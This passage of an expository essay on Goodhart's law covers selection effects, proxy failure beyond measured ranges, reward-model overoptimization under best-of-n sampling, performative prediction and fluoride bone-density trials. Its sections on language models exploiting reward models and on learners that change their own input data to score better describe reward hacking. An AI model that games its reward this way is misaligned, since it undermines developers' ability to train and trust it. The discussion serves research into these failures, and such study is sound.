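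Selection can still reverse the relation in other ways. Early success may help people enter the group that researchers study, for instance by winning them funding, which would produce Berkson's paradox. If there are also several routes to the top, a late surge could work like the lucky break in the income example, so that the very best adults have weaker early records even though early ability helps everyone. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations, and data from chess and athletics, in which selection made early predictors look weaker or reversed. The size of this effect depended on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

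Güllich and colleagues advise against choosing young people by top early performance, and favour those who are above average but not at the top. That advice needs evidence that the above-average group does better on average, and the fact that most champions were not top juniors does not show this. Testing it would require following the best juniors and those just below them into adulthood, and that comparison is missing. The odds ratio of 49 does not supply it, because it compares junior internationals with everyone else, including hobbyists.

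### Plateaus in selected groups

Kell and Wai note that height correlates little, or even negatively, with performance among professional basketball players. Selecting players for both height and skill can produce that pattern even if height always helps.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose performance is the sum of height and skill, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, and a league admits only people whose total is at least 4:

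| Height | Share admitted | Average performance of those admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.13% | 4.28 |
| +2 | 2.3% | 4.37 |
| +3 | 16% | 4.53 |

Two extra units of height add two units of performance in the population, but only a quarter of a unit among the players. A researcher who studied only a few dozen players would probably report a plateau. Yet someone with a height of +3 is about 120 times as likely to get into the league as someone at +1, and data on players alone can't show that advantage.

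To separate the two explanations, we should group people by the proxy before any selection for success, then find the average goal in each group. Terviö also did this, dividing the Finnish men into a hundred groups by test score. Average earnings rose with test score throughout, and slightly faster near the top. Aghion and colleagues, whom Terviö cites, found the same for a different goal, becoming an inventor. About 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

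The highest group in Terviö's analysis is the top 1%, so the analysis could miss a downturn among the top 0.01%. Looking up the test score of Finland's highest earner would not help, because he is unlikely to be the top scorer under either explanation.

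## How a sound correlation fails outside its measured range

We can't say anything about the earnings of the top 0.01% in Finland without assuming that the relation Terviö found continues beyond the data. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways such an assumption can fail, even if the correlation in the data is real. In model insufficiency, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the formula fitted to it is too simple. In a change in regime, the relation itself is different beyond some point.

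### A curve that passes for a straight line

Manheim and Garrabrant write model insufficiency as:

M = G(sᵢ) + G′(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is one case, and G′ is best read as the proxy's error in that case, although the symbol often means a function's slope. The error is small in the cases people observed, but selecting for a high proxy value leads to cases where it is large.

Suppose a farmer wants the largest possible harvest from each plot, and that d bags of fertilizer increase the harvest by this many tonnes:

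G = d − 0.1d²

The farmer doesn't know this formula, and tries doses spread evenly between 0 and 1 bag. Dose and harvest then have a correlation of 0.9996. The best straight line through the results is 0.9d + 0.017, and the farmer uses its predictions as a proxy for the real gain:

| Bags | Predicted gain (tonnes) | Real gain (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
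| 2 | 1.82 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 9.02 | 0 |
| 15 | 13.52 | −7.50 |

Between 0 and 1 bag, the prediction is off by at most 0.017 tonnes. But the actual gain peaks at 5 bags and falls back to zero at 10. Beyond 10 bags, the crop would do better with no fertilizer. The predicted gain keeps rising, so a farmer who trusted it would use as much fertilizer as possible.

A more careful farmer could fit a curve, but would need a lot of data to detect it because harvests also vary for other reasons, such as soil. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes, the farmer needs about 1,400 plots for an 80% chance of detecting the curve at the usual 95% confidence level. Even then, the farmer could only place the peak between about 3 and 15 bags. Testing a wider range of doses helps much more than testing more plots. The number of plots needed is inversely proportional to the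 fourth power of the range's width, so about 90 plots are enough with doses of up to two bags.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example from machine learning. A developer may fit a simple polynomial, such as a straight line, because the higher-order terms (those in d², d³ and so on) are small in the data. Selecting for high predictions then leads to cases where those terms matter. They think this failure most often happens because people study a complex system before anyone has optimized it, so all their observations come from its ordinary range.

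### A relation that changes beyond some point

For a change in regime, Manheim and Garrabrant give this model:

G = M + x, if M ≤ a

G = M + y, if M > a

The goal minus the proxy equals x below the boundary a and y above it. If x and y are fixed numbers, the goal jumps once at the boundary and then keeps rising with the proxy. For example, with x = 0, y = −3 and a = 5, a proxy of 5.1 gives a goal of 2.1, but any proxy above 8 gives a goal above 5 again. For the goal to keep falling, y has to fall faster than the proxy rises.

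Their two examples are both about wind. Some instruments read too low when the wind is stronger than they were built to measure. Measured wind speed may be a good guide to damage in ordinary storms, but above that limit the damage is worse than the reading suggests. Here the fault is in the measurement. In the other example, the world itself is different. Wind speed depends on height in one way within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where friction with the ground slows the air. Above that layer it depends on height in another way, so even a formula that is exactly right near the ground will be wrong higher up. (Someone who builds windmills can also change the relation, because many windmills close together slow the wind.)

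Robert Wadlow's height is also an example of a change in regime. The curve is faintly visible in the farmer's plots, so enough plots would reveal it, but measurements of healthy players contain no information about what gigantism does to the body.

The two subtypes are not always easy to tell apart. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a missed curve as model insufficiency in their polynomial example, but elsewhere they classify a missing cause that has a nonlinear effect as a change in regime. Someone using a proxy mainly needs to know whether more data from the same range could expose the error.

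### A limit that few cases reach

A proxy can also fail because the possible cases are limited. Among ordinary students, those who spend more time on mathematics may also spend more on history, because some students work harder than others. The limited number of hours in a day hardly affects this correlation, but a student who spends every waking hour on mathematics has no time left for history.

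*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example. The proxy M and the goal G follow correlated bell curves, but only points within a certain distance of the origin are possible. If we set the correlation to 0.8 and the distance to 5, a point is possible only if M² + G² < 25. This rules out only about one in 5,000 of the points that the bell curves would otherwise produce, and the correlation stays at 0.80.

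Without the circular boundary, the average goal at a proxy value of M would be 0.8M. With the boundary, the most likely goal still follows this line until it meets the circle at a proxy of about 3.9. Beyond that point, the circle limits the goal to at most √(25 − M²), which falls to zero as the proxy approaches 5. The average goal starts to fall slightly earlier, at a proxy of about 3.65, because the boundary first removes the cases with the highest goals.

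A search that draws cases at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy goes through these stages as it grows:

| Proxy value | Average goal there | Draws needed to expect one case beyond it | Draws needed without the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.39 | 800 | 740 |
| 3.65 | 2.71 | 14,000 | 7,600 |
| 3.9 | 2.65 | 78,000 | 21,000 |
| 4.5 | 1.98 | 130 million | 290,000 |
| 4.8 | 1.27 | 400 billion | 1.3 million |

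The searcher's results improve up to about 14,000 draws, then get worse very slowly, because few cases with very high proxies fit inside the boundary. A case with a proxy of 4.5 would normally have a goal of about 3.6, but the boundary allows at most 2.18, so only cases with at least 2.4 standard deviations of bad luck fit.

The correlation makes these cases rare. If proxy and goal were unrelated, the searcher would need about 360,000 draws to expect one case beyond 4.5. That rises to 1.1 million draws at a correlation of 0.5, 130 million at 0.8 and about 500 quadrillion at 0.95. A strong correlation therefore delays the worst of the failure, often beyond the reach of any practical search. But the goal starts to decline sooner at a correlation of 0.8, after about 14,000 draws, than at 0.5, after about 31,000, although it first reaches a higher peak, 2.7 compared with 1.8.

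These figures assume that the searcher draws cases at random. Someone who can construct a case, as the farmer can choose any dose, could reach a proxy value of 4.99 on the first try, and the correlation would then give no protection.

### Whether the regressional effect is a Goodhart failure

Removing the boundary leaves only regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as M = G + normal(μ, σ²), where the last term is normally distributed noise with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A search of 130 million draws would then end at a proxy of about 5.7 and an average goal of 4.5, which is higher than any smaller search would achieve on average. With the boundary, the same search ends at a proxy of about 4.5 and a goal of 2.0, which is lower than a search of 800 draws would achieve.

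Manheim and Garrabrant classify Lewis's "tails come apart" picture as regressional Goodhart, as does *Goodhart Taxonomy*, even though the picture is about extreme values. This classification is right because the relation between proxy and goal never changes in Lewis's picture. *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes the two effects with an unbounded bell-curve model, in which only the regressional effect remains.

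*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to including the regressional effect and offers two possible definitions of Goodhart's law. Under the broader one, attempts to optimize a goal through an imperfect proxy will often fail. The narrower one counts only failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. The critic prefers the narrower definition because the law's name seems to suggest that something unexpected has gone wrong, but concedes that people may find the separation of the tails surprising. A broader category could then make sense if it covered highly correlated measures that lose more at the top than people expect.

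In his reply, Manheim refers the critic to the 2018 paper and to later work, but does not defend including regressional effects. The paper's definition supports the critic. It describes a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between goal and proxy. In the regressional model that relationship does not collapse, and the correlation is weaker among the top scorers only because of range restriction.

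The regressional effect can still do harm if the noise has heavy tails, and in that case *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises against optimizing too hard.

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes instead to sort the failures by what the optimizer got wrong: which things cause which, the functions that connect them, or how the random parts are distributed. These are all errors of knowledge, and according to the paper, an ideal decision-maker would run into Goodhart problems only through ignorance or a lack of computing power. In this scheme, the farmer was wrong about a function. The scheme helps find the cause of a failure, but the older one is better for deciding whether to keep increasing the proxy.

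### Why weak optimization gives little warning

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation estimates a value within the range of the data, and extrapolation estimates one beyond it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because a system's behaviour can change sharply as optimization gets stronger, and there may be no sign of this while optimization is weak.

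In the bounded example, a searcher who makes 800 draws reaches a proxy value of about 3, for which the correlation predicts a goal value of 2.40. The true average is 2.39, a difference too small to notice. At 14,000 draws, the prediction is 2.92 and the average is 2.71. The goal value is still higher than in the smaller search, so the searcher seems to have good reason to continue. At 130 million draws, the prediction is 3.6 and the average is 1.98.

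How much warning people get depends on the type of failure. The farmer would get some, because at two bags the harvest is already 12% below the prediction, and the gap grows steadily from there. A sharp change in regime gives no warning until someone crosses the boundary. Even a gradual shortfall is visible only to someone who keeps measuring the goal, and people often use a proxy because they can't do that.

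Regressional errors are easier to correct because we can measure their size in the observed range. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a Bayes estimate, which combines a measurement with prior knowledge of which values are plausible. In their example, the goal has a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement is always either 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. Choosing the top half by raw measurement mostly selects cases that were measured too high, and their average goal value is no higher than that of the rest. But a reading of 10.5 almost certainly means a goal value of 0.5, and a reading of −9 almost certainly means a goal value of 1. Choosing the top half by these corrected values raises the average goal value by 0.8.

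In principle, the same method works for extremal Goodhart. A farmer who gave some weight to the possibility that too much fertilizer harms crops would not order 15 bags based on tests with one. But this works only if the farmer's prior beliefs include the right possibilities and give them enough weight. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior can be relied on to reveal the flaws in a proposal optimized to score well under that prior. They add that human judgement would be unreliable here too, so the problem would remain even for a machine whose judgements of value matched a person's perfectly. One alternative they discuss is the quantilizer, which limits optimization by choosing at random among the better options.

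They also suggest that the four mechanisms appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Solving the early ones is therefore no evidence that the later ones are solved. The order fits the bounded example, where the regressional gap is present from the first few draws and the extremal decline starts after thousands. It fits the farmer example less well, since ordering 10 bags takes no more searching than ordering one. The failure there depends on how far the new dose is from the tested ones.

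### Benign, weak and strong cases

The mechanisms describe why a proxy fails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, provide names for what happens to the goal. They use the same kind of threshold as Manheim and Garrabrant, and distinguish four outcomes as it rises as far as it can go:

| Outcome | Correlation among the cases kept | Expected goal among the cases kept |
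| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its minimum |

In the unbounded bell-curve model, the correlation fades among the top scorers, but the expected goal still grows without limit as the score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this remains true when the error depends on the goal, as long as the two jointly follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error.

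*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a simple example of the weak case. The goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy is the goal plus an error from an exponential distribution, in which each equal increase in size makes an error less likely by the same factor. If the average error is 0.1, the expected goal among cases that pass a threshold on the proxy rises until the threshold reaches 1, which about a tenth of cases pass, and then stays at 0.90. Raising the threshold further removes the same proportion of cases at every level of the goal, so more optimization neither helps nor harms.

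The farmer's proxy is a strong case if the dose has no limit, because the harvest gets worse without end. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the strong case differently, from a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest.

The bounded example can be classed as weak or strong, depending on the definition. Its expected goal falls from a peak of about 2.7 to zero, halfway between the lowest possible value of −5 and the highest of 5. That makes it weak by the formal definitions in the table, even though pushing the proxy further does real damage. But in their main text, Majka and El-Mhamdi also call a case strong if the expected goal decreases as the proxy is optimized, as it does here.

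El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier defined "weak" and "strong" differently, calling a case weak if the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers is near zero and strong if it is negative. By their definitions, the bounded example is strong, and the bell-curve model is a very weak Goodhart's law even though its goal never stops rising. The later definitions are more useful for deciding how far to optimize, because they are based on the goal itself.

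## How an optimizer moves away from the data behind its proxy

The farmer could test the straight line in the usual way, by fitting it to some of the plots and comparing its predictions with the harvests on the rest. The line would pass because those remaining plots also received between 0 and 1 bag, but the farmer would learn nothing about the harvest from 15 bags.

AI developers test reward models in much the same way. A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs, and developers usually train it on judgements of which of two outputs is better. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced 100,000 such comparisons from a language model's outputs and held out 10% of them. A test on held-out comparisons covers the kind of output the language model gives before anyone optimizes it against the reward model.

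An optimizer selects cases that were rare in the data used to build the proxy, so few examples like them shaped it. It also favours cases whose proxy scores are too high, as in regressional Goodhart. A test on held-out data includes cases regardless of their scores, so it measures the proxy's typical error but not its error among the top scorers.

This problem differs from overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its data and does badly on new cases of the same kind, a failure that a held-out test catches. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that overoptimization has another source: the data do not cover everything the optimizer could choose, so no one can tell from the data what its choices will lead to.

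### How much the error can grow

We can still put a limit on the damage if we know how far the optimizer has moved. Suppose that case s has probability p(s) in the old data and probability q(s) among the optimizer's choices. Let e(s) be the size of the proxy's error, |M(s) − G(s)|, and let w(s) = q(s)/p(s), which is how many times as likely the optimizer makes that case. The average error among the optimizer's choices is then:

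sum of q(s)e(s) = sum of p(s)w(s)e(s)

The right-hand side is the average of w × e over the old data. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-square values:

average of w × e ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of e²)

The last factor is the root-mean-square (RMS) error on the old data, which a held-out test can estimate. The factor before it depends only on how far the optimizer has moved, and we can express it through the chi-squared divergence, χ², a distance between distributions that equals the average of (w − 1)² over the old data. Multiplying out the square gives the average of w², minus twice the average of w, plus 1. The average of w is 1, because the probabilities q(s) add up to 1, so the average of w² is 1 + χ². This gives the bound:

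average error after optimization ≤ √(1 + χ²) × RMS error on the old data

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality, up to a constant, to analyse how language models exploit reward models.

The bound limits the error only if every case the optimizer might choose had some probability in the old data. A dose of 15 bags had none in the farmer's trials, so χ² is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. The derivation also assumes that e(s) is the same before and after optimization, so the world must not change in response to the optimizer.

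### The numbers for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimize a language model's output. The developer generates n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Let u be an output's rank, meaning the share of the model's outputs that score below it. If scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, the rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, which makes nuⁿ⁻¹ the weight w. Its average square is:

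1 + χ² = ∫ n²u²ⁿ⁻² du = n²/(2n − 1), with u running from 0 to 1

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, lists the equivalent χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) and derives the KL divergence, a more common measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The KL divergence is the average of log w over the optimizer's choices. Because the average of log u among winners is −1/n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

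An invented reward model shows how close the error can come to the limit. Suppose it scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs exactly right but overrates the other one by 10 points, enough to put it above all the rest. The RMS error is √(0.001 × 100), or 0.32 points. A held-out test of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of including no bad output at all. Best-of-n sampling picks a bad output whenever the n draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last two columns give the winner's average error as a multiple of the RMS error on the old data:

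| n | KL divergence (nats) | Upper limit on error | Error in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 22 | 20 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 173 | 32 |

For large n the limit is close to √(n/2). A developer who tried this reward model with n = 16 would see a bad output about once in 63 prompts, and might reasonably conclude that it was safe to optimize the proxy harder. But with n = 1,000, 63% of the chosen outputs are bad.

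### Why the error is usually smaller

These limits are worst cases, which a proxy reaches only if its error on each output is proportional to w. Because w has a different shape for every n, no single proxy can reach the limit at every n. If the size of the error is unrelated to the score, the average error does not grow.

A limit on the size of the error also helps. In the example, no error exceeds 10 points, which is 32 times the RMS error, so the average error cannot exceed 10 points however large n becomes. Likewise, if both the proxy and the goal run from 0 to 1, the error cannot exceed 1.

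Light tails in the error help even more. If the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an inequality that Mroueh applies to rewards limits the average overestimate to σ√(2 × KL). That is 1.9σ at n = 16 and 3.4σ at n = 1,000, compared with 2.9 and 22 in the general bound. A proxy of pure bell-curve noise would come close to this limit, since the highest of 1,000 draws is on average 3.24σ above the mean. The invented reward model does much worse because its errors are rare and huge, and an RMS figure does not distinguish them from frequent small ones.

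The optimizer also moves a shorter distance if the model often repeats itself. Many papers treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the proxy prefers one of them. The preferred answer can become at most twice as likely, however many draws the developer makes, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The error can grow at most 1.4-fold. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same output twice in n draws, as with long answers.

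This growth can actually occur. Huang and colleagues prove that for any reasonably large n there are problems in which best-of-n sampling falls short of a good policy (a rule for choosing outputs) by roughly √n times the RMS error, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that for any method that uses the same reward model, there is a problem in which it falls short of some better policy by at least a quarter of √(1 + χ²) times the RMS error, where χ² measures how far that better policy is from the old data. More computing power does not help, because the method lacks information about the goal.

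The KL divergence is a much poorer guide to these errors than χ². *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers commonly penalize it during training to stop a model from drifting from its starting point and exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. But suppose that an optimized model behaves as before 99% of the time, and otherwise gives an output that the original model gave once in 10 billion draws. The KL divergence is only 0.17 nats, slightly less than for best-of-2 sampling, but the average error could be 1,000 times the old RMS error, compared with at most 1.15 times for best-of-2.

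### When acting on a prediction changes the world

A field responds to 15 bags of fertilizer the same way whether or not someone used a proxy to choose that amount, and searching for a rare output doesn't change how good it is. In these cases the optimizer tries unusual inputs in an unchanged world. But predictions about people can change the situation they describe, because people act on them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route that stops being the fastest because so many drivers follow the advice to take it.

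D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss, or penalty for errors, on D(θ). The model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on D(θ), so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues show that these can differ with an example about a biased coin, which we can recast as loans. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of riskier and safer customers. If it predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. Each percentage point that a prediction moves above or below 50% changes the interest rate, which moves the real default rate by 0.2 points in the same direction.

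A bank that trains a model on the original data predicts 70% and 30%. Acting on those predictions changes the rates to 74% and 26%, so the bank retrains, and after a few rounds both the predictions and the rates settle at 75% and 25%. That model is stable, with an average squared error of 0.188. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, which produces rates of 77% and 23% and a squared error of 0.183. Its predictions are about 7 points off, but its squared error is lower because it makes customers' behaviour easier to predict. It also drives more of the riskier customers into default, which the bank does not want, so performative risk is itself a proxy for the bank's goals.

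Their main theorem shows that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, is below γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. Above that threshold, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The same could happen with a traffic app if a road jams whenever the app shows it as clear and empties whenever the app shows a jam.

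Even when retraining converges, it can lead to the model with the highest performative risk, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows. Suppose two groups of customers have equal default rates when the bank predicts 50% for everyone, but this time each point of prediction moves the real rate by 0.6 points. Retraining leads the bank to predict 50% for both groups, with an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 100% for one group and 0% for the other would push the rates to 80% and 20% and lower the error to 0.20. The stable model has the highest risk, yet it looks perfectly calibrated, since half of the customers it gives a 50% chance of default do default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can meet a much stricter standard of calibration on the outcomes it causes and still have the maximum risk.

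*Dissecting Performative Prediction* rightly cautions against treating all this as Goodhart's law. A prediction can change the world without making a proxy fail, and proxies can also fail for other reasons, as the farmer's does. The two subjects overlap when people respond to a model in order to score well on it. For example, loan applicants may rearrange their finances to raise their credit scores, which is adversarial Goodhart and is also covered by Perdomo and colleagues' framework.

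### Learners that change their own data

A bank may shift its data by accident, but an optimizer can also come to favour such shifts because they improve its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Snow changes the inputs to a crash predictor trained on summer data, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause it. Auto-induced shifts are not always bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer.

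In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easier to predict. Learners with ordinary training did not learn to do this, because that training corrects each prediction only for its own error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the high prediction, although the measure of success was the same as before. Learners that happened to make later numbers easier to predict scored better, so the procedure copied them.

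They found a similar effect in a simulated news service that predicts which articles users will click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among equally accurate learners, it caused larger changes only above 60% accuracy, so weaker learners apparently could not benefit from changing the users. The simulated users drifted by design, so the experiment shows that selection can speed up such drift but does not estimate its size on real services. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's actions go to another, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

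The error bound covers only part of what happened there. If the mix of users changes but each type of user behaves as before, the old errors still apply with new weights. Once a user's interests change, the error measured on that user in the old data no longer applies.

### What fresh data can repair

When the world stays the same, the obvious repair is to measure the goal on the cases the optimizer picks and refit the proxy. A single plot with 15 bags would show the farmer how wrong the line is there. Checking the optimizer's picks is efficient because the optimizer is very good at finding the proxy's errors. In the reward-model example, someone would have to check about 3,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of finding a bad one, but only three winners of best-of-1,000 searches for the same chance.

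Language-model developers can do this by collecting new judgements on the model's current outputs as training proceeds. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues, this reduces overoptimization but is costly, and in many settings impractical. An engineer who cannot run new experiments cannot do it at all. It also requires someone who can recognize a bad output, and it comes only after a failure, such as the failed crop on the test plot. One round is rarely enough, because the refitted proxy will have errors elsewhere and the next search will tend to find them.

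When predictions change outcomes, new data can keep a model up to date without making it good. The traffic app could retrain every day and still be wrong. The bank in the second loan example would see its predictions confirmed every year, because its records cover only customers who were subject to its own model. To learn how they would behave under a different model, the bank would have to deliberately try other predictions or work out the effect of interest rates in some other way. It would first have to notice that its model was affecting the data, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect this in a stream of incoming cases.

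New data can even hide the failure. If a news service has narrowed its readers' interests, their latest clicks reflect the narrower interests, and a model trained on those clicks will predict the readers' choices very well. To detect this narrowing, the service would have to compare the readers' current choices with their earlier ones, or with the choices of similar readers who never used the service.

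## Medical markers that misled when treatment pushed them too far

Medical researchers routinely make the kind of comparison that the news service would need. In randomized trials, they randomly assign patients to a treatment or to a control group, which often gets a placebo (a dummy treatment), and compare the outcomes. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the treatment. A trial can therefore measure a treatment's effect on both the goal and the proxy.

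Before treatment trials, four markers (bodily measurements) seemed to be good guides to health. People with denser bones had fewer fractures, and people with more haemoglobin, lower blood sugar or more HDL cholesterol had less heart disease. Treatments then moved each marker in the direction that looked healthy, but in at least one large trial for each marker, the patients did worse.

### Reversal, side effect or bystander

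When a drug improves a marker but harms patients, there are three main explanations:

- Reversal: the marker protects people over the ordinary range and harms them beyond it.
- Side effect: the marker does what the data suggested, but the drug also does harm by another route, and the harm outweighs the benefit.
- Bystander: the marker never affected the outcome. Something else, such as general fitness, improved both.

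Only reversal is purely extremal Goodhart. Treating a bystander marker is causal Goodhart, like taking up basketball to grow taller, because the marker correlates with the outcome but doesn't cause it.

A trial often can't distinguish a reversal in a marker's own effect from a side effect of the drug. Suppose that each step up in a marker prevents 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, but the dose needed to raise it by d steps causes d² deaths through a side effect. The net change in deaths is d² − 4d. Two steps are best and save 4 lives, four steps save nobody, and five steps cause 5 extra deaths. If the drug had no side effect and the marker's own effect followed the same curve, the trial would find the same number of deaths at each dose as it did with the side effect.

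Researchers have to raise the marker in a different way to tell the two explanations apart. Raising it five steps by a method that does no harm of its own would save 20 lives per 1,000 patients if the drug caused the harm, but would cause 5 extra deaths if raising the marker did. A doctor who has only this drug should stop at two steps either way, but a company looking for a better drug needs to know which explanation is right.

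None of the four markers turns out to be a clear case of reversal, although two of them have curves that look like one.

### Bone density and fluoride

Osteoporosis makes bones lose mass and break easily. Lindsay (1990) notes in *Fluoride and Bone*, an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, that the risk of fracture normally rises as bone mass falls. The standard treatments of the time mostly prevented further loss. Sodium fluoride was the only known drug that made the body form new bone, so doctors had great hopes for it.

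A four-year trial tested sodium fluoride on 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and fractured vertebrae. Half took 75 mg of fluoride a day and half took a placebo, and all of them took calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But the women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. Most of these were incomplete fractures, according to Lindsay, but complete ones were also twice as common as with placebo.

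Denser bone can be weaker because strength depends on how the mineral in bone is arranged as well as how much there is, and a density scan measures only the amount. Lindsay describes several ways fluoride could spoil the arrangement. It enters the crystals that make bone hard and changes their size and structure. The new bone may also be disorganized, more like the woven bone of an immature skeleton than the layered bone of an adult. Fluoride can also leave new bone poorly mineralized, but this happens mainly in people who get too little calcium, so it is less likely to explain the results of a trial that gave everyone calcium.

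Any drug that adds bone would face another difficulty. The inside of a vertebra is a mesh of fine struts, and osteoporosis breaks some of them. Adding mineral to the remaining struts raises the density without reconnecting the broken ones. Lindsay asks whether any treatment that adds mass to such a skeleton can make it strong again.

The spine scan also didn't show changes in other bones. Fluoride added mineral to the spongy bone that makes up most of the spine, but density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of compact bone. Some of the extra mineral in the spine may therefore have come from the limbs, where the additional fractures occurred.

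*Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women* (Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, 1994), a later paper by the researchers who ran the trial, divided the years of observation into ten groups by spinal density. As density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, the rate of vertebral fractures fell to 24 per 100 woman-years. The rate was 52 in the group with a density of 1.6, so the trend appears to reverse at higher densities.

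But women with more fluoride in their blood tended to have gained more density, with a correlation of 0.61, so probably very few reached 1.6 without a great deal of fluoride. When Riggs and colleagues analyzed density, the speed of the gain and blood fluoride together, they found that fractures became rarer as density rose, except in women whose density had risen quickly or whose blood fluoride had risen a lot.

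This suggests a side effect of fluoride rather than a reversal of the relation between bone density and fractures, because the harm was linked to how women gained density, not to density itself. The case still fits the broader definition of extremal Goodhart, because doctors had learned that relation from ordinary bone and fluoride produced a kind of bone that was not in their data. Robert Wadlow's height was similarly misleading because it came from a different process than the height of healthy basketball players.

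Other trials support the main result, though their effects were smaller. *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) combined 11 trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, fluoride had raised spinal bone density by 16%. The risk of a vertebral fracture was 0.90 times that of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance, and the risk of other fractures was 1.85 times as high. The increase in other fractures was larger at high doses and with pills that released the fluoride quickly.

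The effects of small doses are less clear. According to a letter in Kanis, Mallette and colleagues' *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, the design of the 202-woman trial may have magnified fluoride's risks and hidden some of its benefits. The review *The Role of Trace Elements and Minerals in Osteoporosis* cites a meta-analysis in which fluoride reduced fractures only at low daily doses.

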